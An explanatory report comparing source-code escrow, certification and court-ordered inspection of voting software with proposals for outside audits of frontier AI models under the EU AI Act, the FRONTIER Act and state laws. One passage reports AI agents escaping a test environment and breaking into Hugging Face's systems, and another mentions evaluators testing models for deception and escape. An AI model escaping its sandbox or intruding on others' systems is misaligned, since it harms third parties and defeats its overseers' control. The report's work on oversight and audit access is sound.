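# Inspecting proprietary software in public functions: source-code escrow and audit rights in elections, and whether they transfer to frontier AI models

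## Voting software, frontier AI models and what their owners keep secret

Source-code escrow and audit rights are legal arrangements that let outsiders examine software its owner keeps secret. They matter in American elections because private companies write most of the software that counts votes, and most of those companies don't publish their code. The public also depends on the most capable AI models, which a few companies build and keep largely closed, and outside researchers and government institutes now want comparable access to them.

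The problem is older than AI. Joseph Lorenzo Hall, then a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described it in 2006 as an "enclosure of transparency", after the fencing-in of common land in England. Early American voters chose by a show of hands or by voice, so anyone in a small town could keep a private tally. The secret ballot removed some of that openness to stop coercion and vote-selling, but people from opposing parties could still watch the ballot box. When a company's program counts the votes, observers in the room can learn very little. Hall pointed out that election officials couldn't see inside the machines either, and that the experts the public might have trusted to look instead had no easy way to get access.

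*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same situation for AI. Users, insurers, investors and policymakers are affected by AI systems but mostly can't see how they are built and tested, and most outside assessments still rely on public information and public products. The paper defines "frontier" as general-purpose models and systems whose performance is no more than a year behind the best.

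Programmers write software as source code, instructions in a language such as C++ or Java that a trained person can read. A program called a compiler translates the source into executable code, the machine instructions that a computer runs and that people can read only with great effort. Vendors typically deliver the executable and keep the source. An outsider can work backwards from the executable, but Hall notes that this is more complex and error-prone than working from the source. Reviewers who have the source can trace each element into the finished program, recompile the program in ways that show where data goes, and run automatic tools that look for common mistakes.

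Vendors usually withhold source code on the ground that it is a trade secret, meaning information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. An owner who shares the code freely may lose that protection, so even a cooperative vendor will want a signed confidentiality agreement before showing it to anyone. Escrow is a compromise in which the owner deposits the software with a third party or public body that may open or release it only on stated conditions. California's regulations, the Secretary of State's *Escrow of Source Codes*, bar the third party from having any financial interest in the vendor, including shares held in a portfolio. They also require the deposit to include the instructions for building the finished program, without which the source code is of limited use.

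Voting software can win approval even when its source code is public. In September, the nonprofit manufacturer VotingWorks (2026) announced that its system was the first open-source one to earn federal certification. Most other voting systems on the market are closed.

### How a voting system reaches use

The present arrangement dates from the Help America Vote Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the disputed presidential election of 2000. The act created the US Election Assistance Commission (EAC), a small federal agency, and defined a voting system as the equipment, software and documentation that officials use to define ballots, cast and count votes, report results and keep an audit trail. The central piece is usually a scanner that reads paper ballots. The EAC's *Overview of Voting Systems Testing and Certification in the United States* (2025) reports that 90 percent of the jurisdictions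 that answered the agency's 2022 survey used scanners. States and localities, rather than the federal government, choose the machines and sign the contracts, as Shanton explained to Congress in *Federal Standards and Guidelines for Voting Systems* (2023), but federal rules shape what vendors offer.

A vendor writes the code, tests it internally and submits the system to an accredited laboratory, which tests it against the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG). Version 2.0 sets out 15 broad principles and, under them, more than 1,000 requirements, which cover such things as the treatment of stray or faint marks on a ballot and the temperature and humidity in which the hardware must work. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, assesses the laboratories, and the Election Assistance Commission (EAC) accredits them. Manufacturers directly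 pay the laboratories that test their systems, which creates a potential conflict of interest. The EAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* page attributes this arrangement to the commission's lack of legal authority to collect the money itself.

The laboratory then sends a test report with a recommendation, EAC staff review it, and the agency's executive director or a designee decides whether to certify the system. Before the certificate becomes final, the laboratory must deposit with the EAC the source code, the executable, file signatures and a description of the environment in which it compiled the source into the executable. The EAC calls this supervised compilation a trusted build. Its security measures help ensure that the executable faithfully represents the source, since otherwise a clean review of the source would prove little about the program on the machine.

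On June 26, the EAC (2026) certified Verity Vanguard 1.1, a Hart InterCivic voting system that the laboratory SLI Compliance had tested against VVSG 2.0. The certificate confirms that the laboratory's conclusions fit the evidence, but it expressly disclaims any endorsement or warranty.

Federal certification is voluntary under federal law, but states can require it. The EAC counts 41 states that require some part of the federal programme, which may mean a full certificate, testing to federal standards or merely testing by an accredited laboratory. Stella (2026), in *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it*, reports that most states now require federal certification, but the EAC's table lists only eleven states and the District of Columbia as doing so. The table may omit Tennessee, since the same document quotes a Tennessee statute that appears to require certification. The looser requirements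 still affect sales. Ben Adida, who runs VotingWorks, told Stella that the certificate allowed the company to sell in nearly every state, when previously it could sell in very few. States also add their own checks. California sets standards that must meet or exceed the federal ones, and Indiana takes advice from a team at Ball State University.

Counties act last in this process. Brinson Bell (2021), then director of North Carolina's State Board of Elections, set out that state's procedure in *Numbered Memo 2021-01*. A county elections board may consider only systems that the state board has certified. Its members watch demonstrations of the system they favour and at least one rival, make a preliminary recommendation, and try the system out in a real precinct or a simulated election. They then need the state board's approval to replace the old system, and the state board also reviews the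 proposed contract. The county commissioners buy the system. On delivery, the elections board runs acceptance tests to confirm that the equipment works and matches what the state certified.

None of these steps requires anyone at the county to read code. The county also doesn't buy the software outright, since Brinson Bell lists annual licence agreements among the county's continuing duties.

The certification process is slow. The EAC adopted VVSG 2.0 in February 2021 but didn't certify the first system to it until 2025, and VotingWorks waited nearly two years for its own certificate. According to ES&S's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG) Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), the vendor's systems now in use are still certified under version 1.0, which dates from 2005. ABC News' *Trump forces out Election Assistance Commission's final members ahead of the midterms* (2026) reported that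 President Trump forced out the commission's last three members in July 2026. Under the EAC's *Operations in the Absence of Commissioners* (2026), staff may continue to certify systems, but nobody can adopt new guidelines or accredit a new laboratory until there are commissioners again.

### What a frontier model consists of

A ballot scanner's source code contains the rule for deciding whether an oval is filled. Programmers don't write the corresponding rules for an AI model. They write training code, which runs enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, so that the model's outputs improve by some measure. The weights determine what the model does.

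Training a model resembles compiling source code in that it turns readable material into something a computer can run, but nobody can check the weights against the training code line by line. Access to the training code and data, or to the weights, is therefore not quite equivalent to a voting-system reviewer's access to a vendor's source code. An inspector with the code and data can learn how the model was made but may still be unable to predict its answer to a given request. The weights determine the model's behaviour, but researchers can interpret them only partially.

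The weights are also only one part of what a customer uses. When someone types a question into a chat window, or their program sends one through the developer's programming interface, it goes to serving software that runs the model on the developer's computers. This software places system instructions ahead of the question. These instructions, written by the developer or a business customer, set the model's role and what it should avoid. The model computes an answer, and the software sends it back. Safety filters, often smaller models, screen requests and answers for dangerous material and may block either.

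A county keeps its scanner in a warehouse, where officials can seal it and test it again, but the customer of a closed model never holds the product. The developer can replace the weights, reword the instructions or retune a filter overnight without changing the product's name. Brundage and colleagues warn that such changes can make an audit finding misleading within days or weeks. A voting vendor, by contrast, must submit even a security patch for a certified system to the EAC as a change order.

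Developers keep details secret because competitors could profit from them and so could attackers. Voting vendors have made both arguments. Hall dismissed the security argument, since computer scientists had long discredited the idea that a system is secure because nobody knows how it works. That argument is stronger for AI, at least for model weights, because a thief who copies them has the working model and can run it without the developer's filters. Some developers publish their weights, accepting that they can't recall them, but generally keep the training data secret. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details should stay confidential, so they argue for expert inspection under confidentiality.

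A small group of organisations already does some of this work. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, measures how far AI systems can carry out long tasks on their own and whether they could escape their developers' control. Apollo Research, founded in London, specialises in testing models for deception, such as pursuing a hidden aim or behaving differently when they detect a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, part of a government department, tests models for dangerous capabilities and weaknesses in their safeguards. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluates models for national-security risks and is part of NIST, which also vets the voting laboratories. Evaluators' access ranges from a model's answers alone to its weights and internal states. Brundage and colleagues found that developers typically grant any non-public access through one-off contracts whose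 terms the public rarely sees, and can substantially influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication.

### Three purposes of inspection

People may ask to inspect secret software for very different reasons, and much confusion comes from treating "access" as a single good.

The oldest commercial reason for escrow is continuity. California requires a deposit partly so that a county can keep using and maintaining its voting system if the vendor fails to support it. For this purpose, nobody needs to read the code while the vendor is in business, but the county needs a complete copy with build instructions and the right to use it if support ends. For an AI model, the equivalent would be the weights, the serving software and enough specialised computers to run them. A hospital that had built its work around a discontinued model would need the model to keep running, and wouldn't much care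 whether anyone could interpret the weights.

A copy of the source code in a sealed vault does not help find faults before the software is used. Reviewers have to read and attack the software while there is still time to repair it. The federal laboratories exist to do this, but their results have historically been mixed. Hall recorded cases in which their predecessors missed violations of the standards and states then hired their own experts. He added that some serious flaws had appeared only when investigators tested the assembled system, so a good review needed the source code but could not rely on it alone. Most of what AI evaluators do is also meant to find faults before use. Brundage and colleagues propose audits that would check developers' safety claims and internal practices, since a model can do harm inside the company before any customer uses it.

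The exact version of the software matters most when inspection is meant to settle a dispute afterwards. If a losing candidate says a machine miscounted, investigators can't test the claim by examining a later version of its software. Wisconsin legislators wrote an escrow rule for this sort of checking, so that reviewers could verify the accuracy of tabulating equipment. Hall recounts that their original bill would have given the code to anyone who asked. In a dispute over an AI model's answer, the investigator would need the weights, system instructions and filters that were in use when the model gave it, and probably a log of the exchange. Inspection in such disputes is also adversarial, so one side's expert will look for fault and the other side's lawyers will try to narrow the search.

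A single escrow deposit can serve more than one purpose. California's regulations list continuity alongside election integrity and a record of every version. But they also state that the continuity clause doesn't let anyone bypass a contract to see the code, so a right to keep the software running doesn't automatically include a right to study it.

### A narrow task and a state buyer

A voting machine has one narrow job. VVSG 2.0 lists twelve functions for a voting system, from defining elections and ballot styles to producing records for audits, and federal law sets a maximum error rate. Two laboratories can disagree about a test, but they agree on what the machine is for and that a wrong count is a fault. A frontier model drafts contracts, writes software, answers medical questions and does things its developer never listed. Evaluators can write precise tests for particular dangers, but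 they can't write a complete specification for the whole model to pass or fail. An explanation of a virus that is appropriate for a nursing student, for example, may be inappropriate for someone else.

Voting vendors and AI developers also differ in who buys from them. Voting vendors sell almost entirely to public bodies, so a state can make inspection a condition of sale. In California no county may use a system whose source code isn't in an approved escrow facility, so a vendor that refuses escrow has no customers there. Governments also buy frontier models, but they are one group of customers among many, and a developer can turn down a demanding public contract and keep selling to everyone else. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments write audit requirements into procurement, with the strictest for fields such as health and defence. For the systems governments buy, this would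 give them some of the leverage a state has over a voting vendor. It would do much less about a model that a developer uses only in-house, because that model has no buyer.

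## Securing a right of inspection by law or contract

After an election, a candidate who wants a vendor's source code has little to offer in return. The county has already bought the machines, and the vendor can wait until the deadline for challenges passes. Several states therefore secured a right of inspection earlier, while the vendor still needed their approval to sell anything.

### Terms that states set before a sale

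The New York State Senate's *Escrow requirements*, a section of the state's Election Law, requires state and local election boards to obtain a copy of a manufacturer's software and two legal commitments before anyone votes on its machines. The section has applied to every system used since September 2006. The manufacturer deposits a complete copy of the software with the state board. It signs a waiver, drafted by the board, giving up any intellectual-property or trade-secret objection if someone challenging an election result in court asks for independent experts to test the software or the machines. It also consents in advance to any testing that a court or election board orders.

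New York's waiver is unusual because the vendor gives up trade secrecy, normally its best argument against inspection, before any dispute arises. A candidate still has to bring a challenge and persuade a judge to order the tests. The experts work under the court's supervision, and the material goes under seal afterwards. But there should be no separate fight over whether the code is too valuable to show them.

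New York's regulations, reproduced by the legal publisher Justia, also require the state board to have an independent expert review a voting system's source code before certifying it, whether or not anyone sues.

California secures its right of inspection through the application for certification. Counties may not use, buy or contract for a voting system without the Secretary of State's approval, with narrow exceptions such as pilot programmes, according to Public.Law's *Elections Code section 19202*. The certification rules in the California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* require the applicant to sign a confidentiality agreement that entitles the Secretary to demand a working model and the source code for all software and firmware (the software built into a device). The applicant must also disclose known faults, let the federal laboratory send its reports directly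 to the state, and pay for the examination. According to the California Secretary of State's *Voting System Approval*, the examination includes a full source code review and penetration testing, in which experts attack the system to find its weaknesses.

The right continues after certification. GreenInfo's *California Statutes § 19212 Approved source codes* lists when the Secretary may open the escrowed code, including to investigate vote counting and to check that a county's software matches the approved version. The Secretary can seek an injunction against a vendor or escrow company that refuses. Nobody else has this right, so a candidate or university researcher who suspects a problem has to persuade the Secretary's office to act.

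North Carolina gives outsiders more access. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Voting systems* provisions require a vendor to escrow its source and executable code, build scripts, documentation and a list of the programmers who created the software. The list lets an investigator question the programmers as well as read the files. The vendor's chief executive must swear that the escrowed material is the same as what the state's machines run, and must ensure that this remains true. Wilful violation is a felony, and each violation can also cost the company up to $100,000.

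North Carolina's state board must review a voting system's source code, or appoint an expert to do so, before it certifies the system. The General Assembly also gave access to the state's technology department, the county that buys the system and the state chair of each recognised political party. Each may send up to three agents, none of whom may be a competitor of the vendor. A rule in force since February 2024, which GreenInfo reproduces, requires them to write directly to the vendor and copy in the board. Party chairs don't run elections, and a chair whose party has just lost one has a strong motive to inspect the code closely.

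Georgia is at the other extreme. Repella (2023) found in *Transparency Is the Best Policy* that only a certification agent chosen by the Secretary of State receives the source code there. Repella argued that the Secretary should also receive it and be able to pass it to county officials.

In each of these states, a company could keep its code secret by not applying for a certificate, but then no county could buy from it. How well this works depends on how much the vendor wants the market and how easily the state could manage without that vendor. Both factors mattered in North Carolina within months of the state passing its law.

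### Diebold leaves North Carolina

North Carolina's legislature passed a voting-machine law in 2005 because electronic machines in Carteret County had lost more than 4,400 ballots in the previous year's election. UniLect had supplied those machines, but the law applied to every vendor. Diebold Election Systems, which hoped to sell to the state's 100 counties, objected. On November 4, 2005, the day bids were due, Diebold obtained a temporary restraining order that shielded it from criminal and civil liability, according to an account republished by Free Press.

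The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, then joined the case on behalf of Joyce McCloy, a local campaigner. EFF reported in *E-Voting Company Forced to Comply with Election Transparency Laws* (2005) that the judge had dismissed Diebold's suit and told the company to follow the law or face liability.

Three days later the state board agreed to certify Diebold, even though the company had admitted it couldn't meet the escrow requirement. EFF sued the board, arguing that the statute required a review of all the code before certification. The board answered that third-party software was exempt, and the court denied EFF's motion. But the escrow deadline of December 22 still stood, and on the evening of December 21 Diebold told the board it was withdrawing. It offered to help the state "revise" the law so that all vendors could comply.

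EFF was a party to both suits and is scathing about the board in its account, but the Associated Press reported much the same events. In *Diebold withdraws as N.C. voting equipment vendor; only one left*, Robertson (2005) reported that Diebold said it had no permission to hand over code belonging to companies such as Microsoft. Diebold's lawyer doubted that any vendor could comply with the letter of the law. Sequoia Voting Systems had withdrawn earlier that month, which left only ES&S, which said it would comply. Roughly 90 counties needed new or upgraded equipment, and without it some might have to use paper ballots in the May primary.

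So the state kept its rule, and a vendor that wouldn't accept it lost the sale. That left the state with a single supplier and only a few months to equip most of the state, which would make it hard to reject a flawed machine. The elections director, Gary Bartlett, told Robertson that officials had been trying to get as many firms as possible to qualify, which probably explains why the board was willing to certify a company that said it couldn't comply.

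Diebold's point about Microsoft's code was a real difficulty, and New York faced it too. IT World Canada's *Evoting applications to stay public* quotes a Microsoft spokeswoman as saying the company did not put its code into New York's escrow because it feared disclosure to third parties without adequate protection. The state's legislature refused to change the law, according to *NY Legislature Rejects "Microsoft Amendment"* (2007), an item on the technology discussion site Slashdot.

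California avoided this clash by requiring third-party code only where the vendor can disclose it. Vendors can comply with that rule, but it may leave the operating system that the voting program runs on out of the deposit. The application must at least list any off-the-shelf software the system needs, so the state knows which software it hasn't seen.

Frontier developers could raise objections like Diebold's about licensed training data or their cloud provider's software. A law that demanded everything would invite these objections, so legislators would do better to decide in advance how to treat material a developer doesn't own.

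### Contracts that restrict inspection

A state can secure a right to inspect and still leave its counties with contracts that make inspection difficult. Hall collected 55 contracts between vendors and state or local election authorities, searched them for terms such as "source code", "proprietary" and "benchmark", and compared the passages by vendor and date. He used whatever contracts he could get, so the study can't show how common any clause was. Some of the contracts were partly secret. When he asked for two exhibits missing from Solano County's contract with Diebold, the California board that held them refused because they were marked as trade secrets.

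Many of the clauses Hall found would obstruct outside inspection without mentioning it. ES&S's usual terms forbade customers to copy or print any output in which the company claimed proprietary rights, though investigators often need a machine's logs and vote data. Diebold restricted its software to approved hardware and to the customer's own territory, which could prevent a laboratory from testing the software. Diebold also required customers to hand over the source code of any modification they made, and Hall thought this might deter commercial auditors who write their own analysis tools. Hart barred customers from publishing the results of "benchmark tests" without defining the term.

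Other terms made officials cautious. One contract capped damages at its total value, except for breaches of confidentiality, so a county official who wasn't sure whether a log was confidential had good reason to withhold it. Two ES&S contracts made their own terms confidential.

Diebold's 2001 contract with Alaska required the state to install any correction the company sent within ten days. Hall considered forced upgrades extremely dangerous because they could replace software that officials had tested months earlier with a version unknown to them. The clause disappeared from Diebold's contracts after 2003. Customers of a closed AI model get less than ten days before a change takes effect.

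Some buyers secured much stronger inspection rights. Ohio could have the code released from escrow for a temporary audit, or if the vendor failed to fix a bug. Diebold promised Utah that it would cooperate with a security review by an independent third party acceptable to the state, and Michigan could obtain the software for analysis and testing. Hall knew of only one smaller jurisdiction that had secured access to source code, Alameda County. Its contract with Sequoia provided for a review by an independent party if votes were unexpectedly lost, added or changed and the Secretary of State or a court called for an investigation. Sequoia might have to pay for the review. Larger buyers seem to have had an advantage, since a state negotiating for all its counties had more to offer a vendor than one county did.

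### What the European Commission can demand

AI legislation can give a regulator the power to demand information or test a model, or it can give an independent evaluator a right of access. Officials decide when to use a regulator's power and how to respond to what they find, while an evaluator outside both the company and the government can find a problem that officials would rather not pursue. North Carolina's election law provides for both, since the state board reviews the code and party chairs may send their own experts.

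As a regulator, the European Commission has substantial power to inspect AI models. Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, it can request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose AI model. If the replies aren't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to matter across the EU. According to its *Article 92* page, the Commission may request access through programming interfaces or other technical means, including source code, and may appoint independent experts. A provider that refuses faces a fine. The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026) that the Commission could use these powers from August 2.

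The detailed rules followed on August 10. They cover the technical means of access, the selection of experts and the protection of confidential information, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

The EU AI Act names source code but not a model's weights. Weights would have to come under a looser phrase, "further appropriate technical means and tools", which the European Commission repeats in its rules. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reported that a draft of those rules did extend to weights and hosting infrastructure.

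The experts work on the Commission's behalf, much as code reviewers work for California's Secretary of State. A university laboratory that suspects a model has a hidden dangerous ability can write to the Commission but can't use Article 92 itself. Article 92 may also not cover some models, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

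Election law requires a vendor's voting system to pass inspection before it can be sold, but an AI provider can put a model on the EU market without inspection. The Commission can restrict the model's availability later, a power closer to decertifying a voting system than to certifying one.

### What independent evaluators can demand

Europe comes closest to giving evaluators a right of access in its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers may sign to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The code calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators, but Charnock (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, notes that it doesn't specify what this means in practice. Charnock proposes three levels of access, from querying a model with minimal information to examining its internals with comprehensive information, and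 suggests that they correspond to the code's different standards of appropriate access. Without an agreed definition, a developer that allows only queries can argue that this access is appropriate.

In the United States, the first state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). These laws let evaluators read what companies publish but give them no right to check it against the model. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July, goes further. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

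The Hugging Face breach shows how little outsiders can currently demand. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that even this breach did not trigger mandatory reporting. SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, around death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation.

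Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The researchers had no statutory right of inspection, so they could investigate only on terms that OpenAI accepted.

A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give outsiders a much stronger legal basis for inspection. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and imposes heavier duties on bigger companies. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a "large" developer has revenues above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.

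The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The developer would have to give the auditor timely access to the records, staff, systems and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. But the audit would only check whether the developer has followed its own safety framework. If the framework doesn't promise any examination of the model's internals, an auditor may struggle to argue that seeing the weights is necessary.

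A very large developer would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government. This verifier would have the broader task of judging whether the company's safety measures are adequate. It would see unredacted material and report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer could impose security terms on both kinds of inspector, but only the verifier's terms would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect secrets. The verifier's report would have to describe any material limit on its access.

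Even so, the developer would choose and pay both the auditor and the verifier. The bill would bar financial ties between developer and auditor and forbid payment that depends on the result, but neither body could begin work until the developer had hired it. They would not enforce their own access, but the US Attorney General, or a state attorney general who had opted in, could sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill gives no one the power that North Carolina's party chairs have to send experts without the vendor's approval.

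The bill may not pass. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on July 23. OpenAI supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026). But Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the AI bills approved by House committees had reached the floor by mid-September.

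If the bill passed, it would stop states from imposing their own requirements on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The sponsors name the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the Illinois audit requirement could be overridden before any audits begin. A White House framework for developers, still unpublished, is voluntary, so an evaluator could not use it to compel a company to take part.

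### Source code in trade agreements

A government that makes access to code a condition of sale may also conflict with trade law. Article 19.16 of the United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA), which took effect in 2020, forbids each country to require access to the source code of a company from the other two, or to an algorithm expressed in that code, as a condition of importing, distributing, selling or using the company's software. American states impose nearly the same condition on voting vendors.

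The states' election rules are unlikely to breach the article, because the agreement's digital trade chapter doesn't apply to government procurement. The article also protects only foreign companies, so it doesn't affect a state's dealings with an American vendor. Regulators and courts may still require a company to produce source code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or court case, with safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

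This exception supports a regulator's power to inspect much better than an evaluator's right to do so, because it covers public authorities conducting a particular inquiry. A Canadian regulator investigating an American model could rely on it. A general rule that foreign developers must open their code to private auditors before selling anything would be harder to defend. Canada could reduce that difficulty by having the auditors work for the regulator, as the experts under Article 92 do for the Commission.

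It is also unclear whether the article covers weights, which are not source code that someone wrote and are not obviously an algorithm expressed in source code. Other agreements differ in what software they protect. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership, a pact among Pacific countries that the United States never joined, protects only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure.

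### Purchasing as a substitute for certification

Government purchasing would avoid several of these obstacles. The USMCA chapter does not cover procurement, and the FRONTIER Act would displace state audit laws but preserve state procurement rules. A state could therefore refuse to buy any model whose developer won't give the state's evaluators access.

An agency could borrow terms from the better voting contracts Hall describes, such as Utah's outside security review or Alameda County's investigation triggered by unexplained errors. It would also need terms that voting contracts did not need, such as notice before the developer changes the model and a record of which version gave which answer. The contract should probably also guarantee evaluators a certain number of queries and amount of computing power. In experiments on small classifiers, Goyal and colleagues found that queries and computing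 power mattered more than access to a model's internals for measuring unequal treatment of two groups, although that access was decisive for detecting a developer that had tampered with the model's responses.

Other customers might find the result useful, since the same weights can serve a benefits office and a private law firm. But they couldn't rely on it completely, because the developer might give the government's version different instructions and filters.

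States have less leverage over an AI developer because it has plenty of other customers. Diebold left North Carolina even though it had no private buyers there to fall back on. Small agencies would probably fare as badly as most of Hall's counties, so states would do better to negotiate together or through a single master contract. They would also have to be willing to go without the model, which gets harder once an agency has built its work around it.

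A right to inspect models that governments don't buy would require something closer to a licence. The FRONTIER Act would begin to create one by barring large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file with the Commerce Department. Under the current bill, the statement would identify little more than the company, its offices, its owners and people to contact. If Congress required a completed outside assessment before a developer could file, the rule would be much like California's.

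## Asking a court to order inspection

Someone with no right under a statute or contract to inspect software can ask a judge for one, but usually only in a lawsuit where the software is relevant. American courts let each side demand documents, data and objects that bear on the dispute, a process called discovery. The software's owner may not be a party at first. In New Jersey, voters sued state officials, and the vendor joined the case only to protect its code.

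### How judges weigh a trade secret

A judge considers whether the code is relevant to the claim, whether the party seeking it needs it, and how much disclosure would hurt the owner. In Florida, as Amunson and Hirsch explain in *The Case of the Disappearing Votes*, the party seeking the code must show a "reasonable necessity" for it, and the owner must show that disclosure could be harmful. The state's evidence code lets owners withhold a trade secret unless doing so would conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice.

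The US Supreme Court observed in 1979, in a passage Amunson and Hirsch quote, that orders forbidding any disclosure of trade secrets are rare. Judges usually compromise by issuing a protective order, which lets named people see confidential material and limits what they may do with it. Anyone who breaks the order risks punishment for contempt of court.

Companies that sue each other over software routinely inspect source code this way. In a 2013 case summarised in eDiscovery Law's *EPL Holdings, LLC v. Apple, Inc*, the court had EPL's reviewers read Apple's code and take notes on an encrypted computer that Apple supplied. The reviewers couldn't bring mobile phones, so Apple promised them a landline. The order in *Synopsys, Inc. v. Mentor Graphics Corporation*, a dispute between two makers of chip-design software, let the code's owner challenge how much code the other side asked for on paper.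 It also barred the recipient from turning printed pages back into electronic files. Courts have extended the practice to product-safety claims. In 2011, the judge handling the suits over unintended acceleration in Toyota cars signed a *Case Protective Order* for source code.

Because such orders are so common, a judge needs a strong reason to refuse all access to voting software. The Florida judge who refused access in 2006 thought the candidate hadn't shown that she needed it.

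### Florida refuses a losing candidate

Christine Jennings, a Democrat, lost the November 2006 election in Florida's Thirteenth Congressional District by 369 votes. In Sarasota County, her stronghold, about 18,000 ballots on ES&S's iVotronic touchscreens recorded no vote in that race. These blanks, called undervotes, made up 13.9 percent of touchscreen ballots on election day and 17.6 percent during early voting. The rate on the county's paper absentee ballots was 2.5 percent. The touchscreens kept no paper record, so a recount could only add up the same electronic totals.

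Jennings sued within hours after the state certified the result. She asked for eight of the machines and for the source code, which ES&S had already placed in escrow with the state. State and county officials objected that most of this material was an ES&S trade secret. To save time, Jennings conceded that for the purposes of her request and offered to have her experts work under a strict protective order.

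The judge, William Gary, held a hearing a month later. Charles Stewart, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had estimated that about 14,000 of the undervotes were unintentional and that Jennings would have won by more than 3,000 votes without them. He also found that the problem was worst on machines that staff had set up on their busiest days, which suggested that the machines were at fault rather than the voters. Dan Wallach, a computer scientist at Rice University, testified that a malfunction could have caused the undervotes and described the tests that would determine whether one had. ES&S called Michael Herron, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, who blamed the ballot's layout but agreed that Jennings would have won if the undervote had been normal.

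Gary refused access nine days later. He wrote that Jennings's request rested on "nothing more than speculation and conjecture" and that granting it would gut the protection of trade secrets. IT World Canada also reported that he refused on trade-secret grounds.

Gary wouldn't release the code without better evidence of a software fault, but Wallach needed the code to find one. Without it, he could say only that a fault might explain the missing votes. Gary had some reason for caution, since any losing candidate can allege a bug. But Jennings had a large statistical anomaly that ES&S's own expert accepted, and neither she nor her experts competed with the company. A protective order would have dealt with most of ES&S's legitimate worries.

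Jennings and a group of voters asked an appeals court to intervene. The court agreed to hurry but took five months to rule. In *Jennings v. Elections Canvassing Commission* (Browning, 2007), it held that Jennings could raise the issue on appeal if she lost the whole case. By the time it ruled, her opponent, Vern Buchanan, had been in Congress since January.

The House of Representatives, which has the final word on its own elections, asked the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, to examine the machines. The agency checked the software on 115 of the county's 1,500 machines, ran test votes on ten and deliberately miscalibrated or recalibrated two. It reported in February 2008 that the machines had not contributed to the undervote. Amunson and Hirsch, who were Jennings's lawyers, consider these tests far too limited. Academics had also read the code on the state's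 behalf and had not found the cause of the undervote in it. These results make a software fault less likely, but they came from investigators Jennings hadn't chosen, and the last came fifteen months after the vote.

### New Jersey allows thirty days

Plaintiffs in New Jersey eventually got the code because they pointed to totals that didn't add up. Their case, named after state assemblyman Reed Gusciora, began in October 2004. They argued that voting machines without a paper record violated the state's constitution because nobody could verify that the machines counted every vote. Most of the state's counties used the AVC Advantage, made by Sequoia Voting Systems.

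In the February 2008 presidential primary, at least 37 of these machines reported more votes in a party's primary than it had voters. In *The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine*, Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues (2009) wrote that only a software bug could explain this. Until then, the state had maintained that its machines were completely accurate. In April, the court ordered the state and Sequoia to give the plaintiffs' experts both machines and source code, according to *NJ Voting Machines Lawsuit*, a Princeton University page by the computer scientist Andrew Appel.

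Settling the terms took another two months. Judge Linda Feinberg first suggested that Appel visit the warehouse briefly, and the plaintiffs had to explain that the work needed a team and a laboratory. Sequoia then objected to any examination of its code, and Feinberg let the company join the case to defend its intellectual property. An early version of the order would have let the experts report only to the court. Penny Venetis, the plaintiffs' lawyer, told NPR that this was a "pyrrhic victory", and the experts refused to start work unless they could discuss their findings publicly.

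The protective order of June 20, 2008 allowed up to nine computer scientists to work for 30 days in a room at State Police headquarters. They could build a small network with no internet connection and bring in software tools on USB sticks, but they couldn't take anything out on the sticks. They could publish their report 30 days after giving it to the court. Appel's team of six worked without pay.

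The researchers received two machines from Union County and almost 130,000 lines of source code, about 38,000 excluding comments and blank lines. They never received everything the court had ordered. Some of the source code was missing for a second computer inside the machine, which handled audio voting, so they extracted the executable version from its memory and studied that. They also had no source code for the program that counties used to prepare ballots and add up results.

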